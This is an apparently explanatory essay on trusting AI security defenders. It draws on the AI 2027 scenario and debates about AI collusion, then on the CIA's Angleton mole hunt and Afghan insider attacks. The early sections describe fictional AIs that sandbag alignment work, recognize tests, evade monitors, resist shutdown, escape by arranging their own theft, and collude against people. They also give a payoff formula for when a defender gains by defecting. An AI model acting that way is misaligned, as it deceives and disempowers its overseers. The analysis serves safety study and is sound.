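A second audit is more useful if it could find a hidden aim that the first would miss. After a behavioral test, the owner might pay different people, using AI tools from another developer, to inspect the model's internals and training data. Similarly, if a hospital has three defenders built on one base model, and all three inherited an aim that an auditor's methods can't detect, three passes from that auditor are worth little more than one.

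## The AI 2027 scenario and whether AIs would side with each other

An audit examines one model at a time, but a country relies on many AI defenders at once, and they could defect together. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known account of how that might happen, is a fictional month-by-month scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, become far more capable than people and, in one of its two endings, kill almost everyone. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors drew on trend forecasts, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. A story can't establish how likely AIs are to defect together, but this one is detailed enough to show where each defense fails.

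### Older models watching newer ones

The scenario's American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of models called Agent-1 to Agent-5 and uses the older ones to watch the newer ones. At first the watchers are honest and fairly useful. In February 2027, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects Chinese spies stealing Agent-2 and alerts the company, but the theft takes less than two hours and succeeds.

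Staff then need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, so they have Agent-2 help supervise it. By September, Agent-3 is watching Agent-4, and OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human speed. Agent-4 no longer reasons in English, and Agent-3 can't follow its internal language. Agent-3 also tests Agent-4's alignment, but the tests are shorter and simpler than Agent-4's real work, so Agent-4 recognizes them and behaves well.

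Agent-3 still finds that adding random noise to Agent-4's network improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to do them badly. Measurements of Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. But the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and Agent-4 now runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

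In the ending where almost everyone dies, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain assigns Agents 2, 3 and 4 to watch it. Agent-2 and Agent-3 are too weak to understand what they see, Agent-4 is on Agent-5's side, and Agent-5 designed much of the monitoring system.

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, and older, weaker models become useful as monitors again. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so they have to message one another in English, which the older models can read. Researchers ask isolated copies the same questions and catch them in contradictory lies. The older models are no smarter in this ending, but Agent-4's copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and OpenBrain shuts them down.

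### The bargain between the American and Chinese systems

The Chinese company, DeepCent, also has a misaligned model, DeepCent-2. In the deadly ending, DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what it would do in Agent-5's place. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other against people. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons and that only AI can produce a response in time. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, the AIs propose a peace in which a new system, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Consensus-1 is supposedly devoted to both nations but serves the goals of the two AIs that designed it. It waits until mid-2030 to attack with biological weapons, when people have no AI defender outside its control.

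The two countries' AIs bargain because each prefers a share of the world to a war with the other. They may share some ancestry, since DeepCent had stolen Agent-2 and trained it further, but the bargain doesn't depend on that.

Even in the ending where people keep control, a defender betrays its owner. The American model, Safer-4, is aligned in this ending. DeepCent-2 approaches it in secret, admits that it cares nothing for China, and asks what Safer-4 will offer. They agree to divide the resources of outer space according to each side's power. Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty. Chinese officials had some reason to trust DeepCent-2, because it had passed alignment tests designed by Safer-4. But older Chinese models built and ran those tests, in data centers whose security DeepCent-2 controlled. When protests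 break out in China around 2030, the government tries to suppress them, but its AI systems sabotage the effort and the government falls.

### What the authors have since revised

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have changed their dates several times. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been the most likely year in their forecasts, and that their medians were somewhat later. One of their milestones is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The group behind the scenario, AI Futures Project, reports in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's forecasts moved slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

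Kokotajlo has also conceded a flaw in the plot that matters more for anyone relying on AI defenders. He now thinks Agent-4 would probably resist being shut down. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Agent-4 expects people to discover its disloyalty. Because it does much of OpenBrain's security work, it can escape by letting the next Chinese attempt to steal it succeed. It covers the thieves' tracks, and OpenBrain never learns of the theft.

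*AI 2027* has a sequel by the same authors, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they think should happen instead. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown, and superintelligence (AI far better than people at every kind of thinking) arrives in 2040 after a decade of work on alignment. This would give people more time to learn how to verify a defender before they had to depend on one as capable as Agent-4.

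### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects more to the scenario's ending than to its dates. He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous powers of attack while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly unchanged. Yet in the same scenario, AI has cured cancer and aging by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

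He roughly estimates that in an engineered pandemic, better air would cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. With the combined factor of 18, a person with measles who would otherwise have infected 15 others would infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. In software, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with a powerful bug-finder can remove flaws before releasing a program. He admits that this is more optimistic than the prevailing view among security experts.

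The defenses needn't be perfect, because an AI that already has a powerful position might not risk it on an attack that would probably fail in part. But Buterin recognizes that an AI could get around these defenses if it controlled the world's police forces, could hack every country's defenses at once, or persuaded people not to defend themselves. To resist persuasion, he wants people to have an AI that runs on their own devices and is "explicitly loyal to them". This AI could be somewhat less intelligent than the one trying to manipulate them, since it and the person would be working together.

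His defenses depend on loyal AI to different degrees. An engineer can measure what an ordinary air filter removes, even if a disloyal AI designed it. A network of sensors for unknown viruses is harder to check, because a disloyal designer could make it miss one particular virus. A personal adviser is the hardest to check, because its user relies on it to decide whom to believe.

### Where the loyal helper would come from

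Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered that in the deadly ending people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Academics or small companies might work it out in 2028, but that would be too late, and OpenBrain's AIs might sabotage their efforts. In the same discussion, Abram Demski added that AIs would create the defensive technology. If one invention could prevent a takeover, the AIs could fail to produce it or supply a poor version. He thought even hundreds of competing companies might not help, because they would use similar methods and data. Measured similarities between released models give this some support.

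Tom Davidson thought the AIs would struggle to withhold inventions without being caught. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defenses and have human experts draw up their own list. If the experts thought of an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be evidence that it was holding back, and OpenBrain could train it not to. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on what an organization should be doing, so an omission rarely looks suspicious. An AI could fund plenty of impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it. He accepted that this would be harder if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI and wanted those defenses, but he expected its leaders to trust it.

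They also disagreed about timing. Kokotajlo expects making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months, and fears that a loyal AI six months behind a disloyal one would lose. Davidson thinks a six-month delay matters less, since both the physical defenses and the takeover would take years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, doubted that people would build defenses in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared.

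Having more companies makes it more likely that at least one builds a loyal AI, but the benefit is smaller if the same problem could make them all fail. Suppose five companies each have a 20 percent chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67 percent. Suppose instead that there is a 50 percent chance that the methods they all use can't produce loyalty, and that each company has a 40 percent chance of success if they can. Each company's overall chance is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 46 percent.

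People would then have to find out which company had succeeded. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, wrote that learning to evaluate alignment by 2028 seems more important than being able to build an aligned AI. Buterin makes a good case that a takeover would be hard against people with strong, loyal AI help, but he doesn't explain how those people would know that their AI was loyal.

### What a deal between AIs would need

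Even if none of the strongest AIs were loyal, people might be safe for a time if the AIs couldn't cooperate. To make a deal, two AIs with different goals would need a way to communicate, something for each to gain, and some reason to trust each other's promises.

Closing every channel between AIs is difficult when they work on the same networks. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to exchange messages that OpenAI hadn't authorized, and an attacker could leave a proposal in a file it expects a defender to read. Copies of one model need less communication, because each can guess what the others will do. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4's isolated copies all make the same excuse, that their research is too complicated for people to understand. They contradict each other only when questioned in detail.

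Each AI must also expect to do better from the deal than from staying with its owner. AIs with different goals have to divide whatever they win, but copies that want the same state of the world don't, because they all get what they want if any of them wins. In AI 2027, individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, since this happens routinely in OpenBrain's research, but the group tries to preserve itself.

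Trust is probably the hardest condition to meet. As the AI Futures Project points out in its follow-up scenario, each AI does best by cooperating while that benefits it and betraying its partner once it can seize power alone, so neither can rely on the other's promises unless something enforces them. The stolen Agent-4 and its Chinese partner solve this at first by merging their operations so thoroughly that each depends on the other. When they later bargain with the United States and its loyal model, the parties shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and admit foreign inspectors until a jointly designed AI can take over enforcement. Copies with the same goal need fewer such arrangements, because neither gains by cheating the other. But copies can acquire different goals through later training, and perhaps through different instructions, so a defender can't assume that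 an attacker running on the same model shares its goals.

A simple calculation combines these conditions. Let *a* be the value to a defender of staying in service, *b* the value of its promised share, *p* the chance that the takeover succeeds, and *q* the chance that its partner keeps the promise if it does. If failure and betrayal both leave the defender with nothing, it gains by joining the takeover only when *pqb* > *a*. With *p* at 60 percent and *q* at 50 percent, the promised share must be worth more than about 3.3 times as much as staying in service. If the partner is a copy with the same goal, *q* is close to 1, and the share must be worth only about 1.7 times as much as staying in service.

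This assumes that the takeover fails if the defender stays loyal. If the takeover would probably succeed anyway, *a* is worth less, because the defender's owner may soon have nothing to offer it. A defender that expects the others to defect therefore has more reason to defect too, so a coalition that looks stable could collapse quickly.

### Whether people can keep AIs from cooperating

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent most such deals. In his view, collusion among many different systems is fragile because one honest participant can expose the rest. People can make collusion harder by using systems that differ in design, training and knowledge, by limiting what the systems can communicate and remember, and by having some of them look for faults in the others' work.

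OpenBrain ignores most of Drexler's advice. It starts Agent-4 as a copy of Agent-3, the model that will monitor it, and gives hundreds of thousands of Agent-4 copies a shared memory. The scenario is therefore a poor test of his proposal, except where OpenBrain locks the shared memory and the collusion fails.

Yudkowsky thinks such precautions stop working once the AIs are intelligent enough. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that superintelligent systems could reason about one another's code and verify that a commitment was genuine. An AI checking another's designs might then approve a dangerous design in return for half of what the other AI gains, even if their goals were entirely different. People can't analyze a superintelligence's code reliably enough to take part in such agreements, so he expects the AIs to cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

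Nobody knows whether AIs could verify each other's commitments in this way. Current models consist of billions of numbers that people can barely interpret, and a model may not understand its own goals much better than its auditors do. Even in the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, the AIs aren't certain that they have built their bargain into the system meant to enforce it. But Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far more capable than today's, and Drexler's precautions could work for years and still fail against those.

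The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) wants to make the most of the time before then. He describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet capable enough, given people's countermeasures, to disempower humanity. During this period they could secure software, watch for rogue AIs, develop protection against biological weapons and help with alignment research. Each improvement would let people safely use somewhat stronger AIs, which could then help with the next. But AI also speeds up the development of more capable AI, and if that outpaces the safety work, the period will end before the defenses are ready. Carlsmith isn't sure whether people will benefit from such a period, or for how long.

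One threat he names is differential sabotage, in which AIs do safety work badly while doing other work well. An AI could do this long before it could take over. If it made alignment research look slightly more successful than it was, people might move on to stronger systems too soon. Even without sabotage, people may misjudge the AIs' work. Some AIs may also find dangerous ways to act against people earlier than expected.

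### Why a defender might stay loyal

An aligned defender would refuse a deal with an attacking AI to protect its owner, but a misaligned one might also refuse, because it expected the stronger AI to cheat it. Once a hospital's defender has let a powerful AI into the network, for example, the intruder has little further need of the defender. Davidson compares this to revolutions, whose winners often turn on one another because they have destroyed the rule of law. People can make promises that courts will enforce, but an AI planning a takeover is already breaking the law and lying to its owners, so the defender could not count on a court to hold it to a deal.

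People might also offer an AI more than other AIs would. Commenting on Kokotajlo's post, GideonF suggested that one of three misaligned AIs might rather help humanity defeat the other two in return for 80 percent of all future resources than split them equally three ways. Davidson thought a much smaller offer could be enough if the AI valued each further gain less than the last, and that only a few people would have to agree to it. Lukas Finnveden considered it less than 50 percent likely that people would offer a large share of the future, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. Thane Ruthenis objected that a superintelligence would break its word as soon as it no longer needed people, who would have no way to hold it to the deal. His objection is weaker for an AI that people can still switch off.

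One AI that accepted such an offer could expose all the others if people believed it. In the AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival company's loyal model, Elara-3, audit each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people. But Agent-4 has removed the worst evidence from its own logs, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's logs. The human experts find the results ambiguous. The president orders Agent-4 shut down as "more likely than not" misaligned and allows Elara-3 to keep running only under extreme controls, even though its warning was correct.

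## The CIA's search for a Soviet mole

The president's treatment of Elara-3 is fiction, but for much of the 1960s the CIA did distrust people who were trying to help it. From 1954 to 1974, James Angleton ran the agency's counterintelligence staff, which was responsible for protecting the CIA from enemy spies and deception. He was looking for a mole, someone inside the agency who secretly worked for the Soviet Union. His search damaged the careers of loyal officers, helped keep a defector in isolation for years and missed real spies.

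The retired CIA officer Cleveland Cram spent six years on a 12-volume internal history of Angleton's staff, according to The Intercept's *The Complex Legacy of CIA Counterintelligence Chief James Angleton* (2018). The CIA kept those volumes secret, but Cram was scathing about Angleton in a shorter published study, the Center for the Study of Intelligence's *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993). The CIA historian David Robarge is more sympathetic in *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (2009), but he also concludes that Angleton did more harm than good.

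### Why Angleton expected a mole

Angleton had good reasons to be suspicious. As a young officer in wartime London, he learned how the British had caught nearly all the German agents in their country and made many of them send false reports home. The Soviets had run similar deceptions. In the 1920s they controlled a supposed anti-communist movement that several Western services supported, and Polish intelligence, with Soviet help, deceived the Americans and British in the same way until 1952. Decoded Soviet messages pointed to about 300 Soviet sources in the wartime US government. Then Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer and a friend of Angleton's, turned out to be a Soviet spy. While posted to Washington, Philby had visited the CIA 113 times and met Angleton on 22 of those visits. Robarge thinks Angleton was justified in presuming that the Soviets had also penetrated the CIA.

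The British deception had worked partly because the British could read German codes and see whether the Germans believed the false reports. Angleton concluded that a Soviet deception would need similar feedback, and that a mole in the CIA would provide it. His two suspicions now supported each other. If the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, was sending false defectors, it must have a mole to report how the CIA received them. If there was a mole, the mole would have warned the KGB about any genuine Soviet source, so the sources who kept working must be false.

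### Golitsyn's accusations

The KGB officer Anatoliy Golitsyn defected in Helsinki in December 1961. He had heard of an agent called Sasha who had worked for the CIA in Germany, and he thought the man's name began with K and ended in "ski". At first he claimed to know of no other moles in the agency, but he later asked to search the CIA's files for them, and Angleton supported him. By October 1964 Golitsyn had named five suspects and suggested there could be 30 moles. *James J. Angleton, Anatoliy Golitsyn, and the "Monster Plot"* (Royden, 2011) points out that only the accusation about Sasha came from anything Golitsyn had learned in the KGB. He based the others on the CIA's own files and his general knowledge of Soviet methods.

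The first person to suffer was Peter Karlow, a CIA officer who had served in Germany and whose surname at birth was Klibanski. The FBI investigated him and concluded in 1963 that he was not Sasha. The CIA pressed him to resign anyway, reportedly at Angleton's urging. In 1964 investigators identified Sasha as Igor Orlov, a contract agent who had used the name Kopatskiy and had stopped working for the CIA in 1961.

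The search continued because Angleton did not believe that Orlov was the only mole. The FBI joined it in November 1964 and left three months later, after deciding that Golitsyn was unreliable. It found no basis for investigating Richard Kovich, an officer in the Soviet division, but the accusation still froze his career. Golitsyn also suspected the division's chief, David Murphy, who had come to believe in a vast Soviet deception. Angleton's staff cleared Murphy in 1970, but Angleton still distrusted him. Angleton had lunched with Philby, which might have been enough to make him a suspect by the standards of the search. Eventually a member of his staff, Clare Petty, concluded that Angleton must be either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

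Investigators reviewed the files of scores of officers. At a 2012 conference, Robarge said there were between 12 and 16 main suspects (Wilson Center, *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions*, 2014). He explained that an officer under investigation loses access to sensitive work and foreign postings, so a career can suffer even if the investigation finds nothing. Congress later passed two laws, nicknamed the Mole Relief Acts, to compensate three of the victims. The first passed in 1981, more than 15 years after Golitsyn made his accusations.

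### The detention of Yuri Nosenko

In Geneva in June 1962, another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, offered to help the CIA, and he defected in early 1964. He said that the KGB had not recruited Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union before he killed President Kennedy, but a Soviet plant might well have said the same. Golitsyn told Angleton that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect its moles and divert attention from the leads Golitsyn had provided.

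Starting in April 1964, the CIA held Nosenko for more than three years, about two of them in near-total isolation, and tried to make him confess. Angleton usually gets the blame for the detention, but Robarge considers it unproven that he ordered it. The Soviet division was formally in charge of the case, and the agency's leaders approved the detention.

The CIA's first polygraph test of Nosenko was of little use, because someone had told the examiner that Nosenko was a plant and that the test was meant to break his story. The CIA accused him of lying in all his answers, though later reviewers found no sign of deception in his answers to several key questions. He had lied about his rank and some other minor matters, and poor translation had made some true statements look like lies.

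In December 1965 Leonard McCoy, an officer in the Soviet division, wrote a 31-page paper arguing that Nosenko was genuine. Murphy rejected it. McCoy took his argument directly to the CIA's director in 1967, and later that year the agency's Office of Security took charge of Nosenko. The office cleared him in October 1968, noting that he had provided information on about 2,000 KGB officers and 300 KGB agents or contacts. The CIA later hired him to teach counterintelligence.

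Some doubt remains about whether Nosenko was genuine. Robarge told the Wilson Center conference that he probably was, but that the final review had only failed to prove him false. Robarge added that by then Nosenko knew what to tell his questioners. Tennent Bagley, one of the first CIA officers to question Nosenko, was still arguing in 2007 that Nosenko was a plant.

The CIA's distrust of Nosenko also helped a real spy. Nosenko and Golitsyn had each given the CIA a lead to an American military officer in Germany who was passing the agency's material to the KGB. Golitsyn had apparently confused this man with Sasha. Cram thinks the two leads together would very likely have exposed the officer, but Angleton's staff did not follow up Nosenko's because they considered him a fraud. The British also had leads from both men, to John Vassall, a spy in the Admiralty. They searched for a long time using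 Golitsyn's information, then found Vassall quickly when they used Nosenko's. Investigators can check such leads without first deciding whether the source is honest.

### When evidence of innocence counts as guilt

Angleton and Golitsyn believed that any Soviet source who vouched for Nosenko must be a plant too, so no later source could have changed their minds. Golitsyn was the only KGB defector who contradicted Nosenko, and they took this to mean that only Golitsyn was telling the truth.

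Part of this reasoning is sound. A skilled deceiver will give away some real secrets to win trust, so real secrets are weaker evidence of good faith than they seem, but they are usually still evidence. Suppose the CIA thinks a Soviet volunteer is equally likely to be genuine or a plant, and he then names several real Soviet spies. If a genuine volunteer would do this 80 percent of the time and a plant only 10 percent, since the KGB hates to lose its agents, the chance that he is a plant falls from 50 percent to 10 / (10 + 80), or about 11 percent. But if the CIA believes the KGB is so cunning that its plants would also name real spies 80 percent of the time, the names are no evidence either way, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

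To count the names as a sign of guilt, the CIA would have to believe that plants name real spies more often than genuine volunteers do, say 90 percent of the time. The names would then raise the chance that he is a plant to about 53 percent, but naming no one would have to lower it to about 33 percent. An investigator who becomes more suspicious in either case is no longer learning from the evidence.

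Angleton's treatment of Nosenko came close to this. Nosenko's information was valuable, but Angleton did not believe that a man would hand it over because he had got drunk and needed $300. Nosenko also said that a former KGB officer, Alexandr Cherepanov, had been genuine when he passed 103 pages of KGB papers to two American visitors in Moscow in 1963. Angleton decided that the papers were part of a failed deception and that the KGB had sent Nosenko to continue it. A later CIA review found that Cherepanov had been genuine beyond question. By then, an American diplomat who also suspected a trick had returned the papers to the Soviet foreign ministry, and the Soviets had executed Cherepanov.

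Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British in the early 1960s, passed a test that a plant would probably have failed. His first batch of material included lists of Soviet agents abroad. The officers handling him reasoned that no intelligence service would sacrifice so much for a deception, and at first even Angleton agreed that the material was genuine. Golitsyn read the files in 1963 and talked him out of that view. In 1978 a large CIA study concluded that Penkovsky had never been under Soviet control.

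The owner of an AI defender can make Angleton's mistake. Good behavior may not be evidence that a defender is loyal, but it is evidence of disloyalty only if bad behavior would be evidence of loyalty. To avoid this mistake, the owner could write down, before an investigation starts, which results would clear the defender.

### One mole among 1,000 officers

Even a fair test produces mostly false accusations when moles are rare. Suppose an agency has 1,000 officers, one of whom is a mole, and a test that catches a mole 90 percent of the time but also flags 5 percent of loyal officers. On average, the test will flag 0.9 moles and about 50 loyal officers (0.05 × 999), so only about one flagged officer in 57 is the mole.

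The test is still useful, because it reduces the search from 1,000 people to about 51. A flagged officer is almost 18 times as likely to be the mole as one picked at random. That could justify a discreet look at the officer's finances, but not forcing him to resign. A flagged officer would be more likely guilty than innocent only if the test wrongly flagged fewer than about one loyal officer in 1,100.

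Golitsyn's talk of 30 moles changed this calculation. If 30 of the 1,000 officers were moles, the same test would flag 27 of them and about 49 loyal officers, so more than one in three flagged officers would be guilty. Anyone who believed him would have thought each flagged officer about 20 times as likely to be guilty as if there were only one mole.

More tests help if their mistakes are unrelated. With one mole, an officer flagged by two independent tests of this quality would have about a 24 percent chance of being guilty, and one flagged by three would have about an 85 percent chance. But Angleton's suspects often had several suspicious traits for one innocent reason. In its early years, the CIA wanted Russians and Eastern Europeans because they knew the region and had contacts there. Such people naturally had Slavic names, worked in Germany and knew others who had worked on failed operations.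 Counting each trait as separate evidence made loyal officers look guilty.

### How badly the search hurt the Soviet division

Angleton suspected the CIA's sources as well as its officers. If he was right that moles would expose every Soviet the agency recruited, there was little point in recruiting any. Royden writes that this suspicion made recruitment difficult, and that veterans of the period say it paralyzed operations.

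Accounts differ on whether the search paralyzed the CIA's Soviet operations. At the Wilson Center conference, John Prados of the National Security Archive, a research group, counted at least ten major Soviet spies whom the CIA developed between 1975 and 1985, and none under Angleton. Robarge replied that internal records showed the Soviet division "alive and kicking" throughout, though they also contained warnings that its activity was declining. He placed the height of the search between 1964 and 1970 and said that activity then recovered after a reorganization. The journalist David Wise answered that some activity did not rule out paralysis. Bagley, who had worked in operations against the Soviet bloc, denied that there had been any paralysis.

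Prados's count goes too far if it means that the CIA had no good Soviet sources in those years. The CIA was already running Penkovsky in 1961 and later ran Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer whom the FBI had recruited in 1962. But Bagley had helped build the case against Nosenko and had his own reputation to defend. Robarge had access to internal records, but records of activity don't show how many potential sources the division failed to recruit or refused to believe. The search seems to have seriously weakened the division for several years without shutting it down. Even Cram, who was hostile to Angleton, thought it a slight exaggeration to say that the search had shattered the CIA.

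For individual sources, the harm could be much worse. Yuri Loginov, a KGB officer, gave the CIA information for more than six years. According to Time's *Stalking The Red Intruders*, Angleton decided that Loginov was a plant, and in 1969, after he was exposed in South Africa, the authorities there handed him to West Germany for a spy swap with the East. Ten years later, a CIA review found that he had been genuine. Bagley told the conference that others had badly misreported this case, but he did not say how.

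The damage extended to allied services. Petty cast suspicion on Leslie James Bennett, a civilian in the Canadian security service, and Angleton suggested that the Canadians consult Golitsyn. The Canadian service dismissed Bennett in 1972, although he had passed his polygraph tests and it had no substantial evidence against him. Canada eventually exonerated him and found the real spy.

Some of Angleton's defenders credit him with keeping moles out of the CIA. Cram calls this nonsense and lists two who got in during his tenure, one working for Czechoslovakia and one for China. Bagley objected that the Czechoslovak agent, Karl Koecher, began his betrayal only as Angleton was leaving. Either way, Angleton paid little attention to services other than the KGB. The CIA later learned that all its agents in Cuba had been working for the Cubans.

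### Ames, Hanssen and Kelley

The CIA's director forced Angleton to retire in December 1974, and the agency moved from too much suspicion toward too little. Robarge told the Wilson Center conference that security grew lax and that ambitious officers avoided counterintelligence, which became a place to put problem employees.

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the KGB in the spring of 1985. He continued for almost nine years, until the FBI arrested him on February 21, 1994 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case*, 1994). His information led to the deaths of at least ten CIA and FBI sources. Ames and Robert Hanssen, another American spying for the Soviets, confirmed that Polyakov, whom Angleton had always considered a plant, was working for the United States. The Soviets then arrested and executed Polyakov.

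Ames hardly hid his wealth. *CIA Traitor Aldrich Ames Pleaded Guilty to Espionage for Russia* (Burgess, 2021) quotes a remark about his house and Jaguar, which Ames could not have bought on a government salary. He paid $540,000 in cash for the house. He also passed two polygraph tests while spying, and the CIA left him in place.

Unexplained wealth was a better clue than a Slavic name. Suppose 90 percent of moles but only one loyal officer in 1,000 had money they could not account for. In an agency with one mole among 1,000 officers, an officer with such money would have about a 47 percent chance of being the mole, which would justify an investigation. A wife's inheritance might explain the money, but investigators could check that.

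Memories of Angleton seem to have contributed to the CIA's slowness. Its inspector general wrote that an "Angleton syndrome" was weakening counterintelligence, and an editor's introduction to Heuer's *Nosenko* says the rejection of Angleton was partly why the CIA was reluctant for years to suspect even Ames. But Robarge also blames a lack of cooperation between the CIA and other agencies, so fear of another witch hunt was probably only part of the reason.

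After Ames, the CIA strengthened its routine checks. Harold Nicholson, another CIA officer, started spying because he had seen how badly the agency handled the Ames case and thought he would not be caught. Financial disclosures and polygraph tests helped investigators catch him fairly quickly. These checks applied to officers whether or not anyone had accused them, so they did not depend on an informer like Golitsyn.

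The FBI then made both kinds of mistake in a single case. While looking for a mole who had given American secrets to the Russians, it settled on Brian Kelley, a loyal CIA officer. The mole was Hanssen, an FBI counterintelligence agent, who went on spying until his arrest in February 2001. Robarge told the conference that the FBI had refused to accept that the mole was probably one of its own people. In 2003 the Justice Department's inspector general concluded that Hanssen had escaped detection because of long-standing weaknesses in the FBI's counterintelligence and internal security, not because he was especially clever.

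Angleton's staff and the FBI each accused loyal officers while overlooking a real spy. Both needed better evidence, and they would not have gotten it by adopting a level of suspicion between Angleton's and that of the more trusting agencies of the 1980s. For a given test, lowering the threshold for accusation means catching more moles but also accusing more innocent people.

### Suspecting a model instead of an officer

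An owner can investigate an AI defender in ways that no agency could investigate Nosenko. Engineers can copy the model, give each copy the same situation with one detail changed, and compare the results. They can also inspect its internal activity and restart it from the same state as often as they like. Interrogators could not return Nosenko to his state before the first interview, and after years of questioning he knew what they wanted to hear. Repeated tests do not solve the problem if the model recognizes them, but they let investigators measure errors that Angleton could only guess at.

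Finding a hidden aim in a model also has different consequences from finding a mole. An agency that removes one mole from 1,000 officers still has the other 999, but if a model acquired a hidden aim in training, all 1,000 copies of it have that aim. Giving the copies different instructions or separate tasks may change how they behave, but it doesn't remove the aim.

Suppose the chance that the model has such a flaw is one in 1,000, and the owner uses a test with the same error rates as before. If the test flags the model, the chance that it is disloyal is again about one in 57. An owner who discarded it would therefore lose a sound workforce in about 56 cases out of 57. A hospital that had dismissed its human analysts might have nobody to replace the model that night.

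To decide whether to keep the flagged model, the hospital should compare its expected losses with and without it. Using the figures from the earlier example, an attack would succeed 30 percent of the time without an AI defender, but only about 6.5 percent of the time with a defender that has a one in 57 chance of being disloyal. The hospital would therefore be much safer keeping the model, even if an attack did ten times as much damage when the defender was disloyal. But suppose the chance of a hidden aim before the test were 3 percent, as it would be for an officer if Golitsyn had been right about 30 moles. A flag would then raise that chance to about 36 percent, an attack would succeed about 35 percent of the time, and the hospital would be better off without the model. Nobody knows which starting figure is closer to the truth for current models, so an owner should be wary of anyone who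 claims to be sure.

The hospital also has options between fully trusting the model and dismissing it. It could take away the model's power to disconnect machines but keep reading its warnings, and have people check the ones they can, as the British did with Nosenko's lead to Vassall. It could bring in a model with a different training lineage before retiring the first. It should also be careful about letting one AI system investigate the others with access to all their records. Golitsyn made more accusations after he started reading the CIA's files, and Royden concludes that no defector should see more of an agency's information than he brought with him. An AI auditor needs more access than that, but people can require evidence that someone else can check before they act on its accusations.

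A mistaken dismissal is easier to reverse for a model than for an officer. If later tests clear the model and the hospital has kept its parameters, the model can return to work the same day with its skills intact. Congress compensated Karlow for his forced resignation but could not restore his career.

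## Insider attacks in Afghanistan and the theory of disloyal guards

The American-led coalition in Afghanistan needed the Afghan soldiers and police it was training, though it knew that some of them would turn their weapons on its troops. The CIA could manage without most of the people it suspected, but the coalition planned to hand the country's security over to the Afghan forces by the end of 2014, so it kept them on and tried to limit the harm the disloyal ones could do.

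### The attacks from 2008 to 2014

Soldiers called these insider attacks "green-on-blue", with green for the Afghan forces and blue for the coalition. The figures below come from Long War Journal's *Green-on-blue attacks in Afghanistan* (2012), which the online publication updated until 2017.

| Year | Attacks | Coalition deaths | Share of all coalition deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 2 | under 1% |
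| 2009 | 5 | 12 | 2% |
| 2010 | 5 | 16 | 2% |
| 2011 | 16 | 35 | 6% |
| 2012 | 44 | 61 | 15% |
| 2013 | 13 | 14 | 9.9% |
| 2014 | 4 | 4 | 6% |

Public counts of insider attacks are probably too low, because the coalition classified the full total and rarely announced attacks that hurt nobody. The Associated Press counted 21 attacks in 2011 and 45 in 2012, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Afghan violence falls, but insider attacks up in 2012* (2013). Insiders caused 15 of the coalition's 53 deaths in August 2012, according to CSIS's *Afghanistan* (2012).

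Attackers were still very rare. The Afghan army and police had about 345,000 members by August 2013, according to the Department of Defense's *Report on Progress Toward Security and Stability in Afghanistan* (2013), so even in 2012, the worst year, there was only about one reported attack for every 7,800 members. The rest of the force was taking heavy losses in the same war. An average of 535 Afghan soldiers and police were killed each month in 2012, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Report confirms high toll from Afghan insider attacks in 2012* (2013).

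### What investigators found about motives

Investigators could confirm in only a few cases the obvious explanation, that the Taliban had planted its own men in the Afghan forces. The Department of Defense's *Report on Progress Toward Security and Stability in Afghanistan* (2012) covers 79 attacks between May 2007 and September 2012. Investigators tentatively attributed 5 to infiltrators, 11 to men whom insurgents had recruited or coerced after they joined, and 30 to personal motives. They linked 3 more to insurgents, though the nature of the link was unclear, and could not explain the remaining 30, often because the attacker had died.

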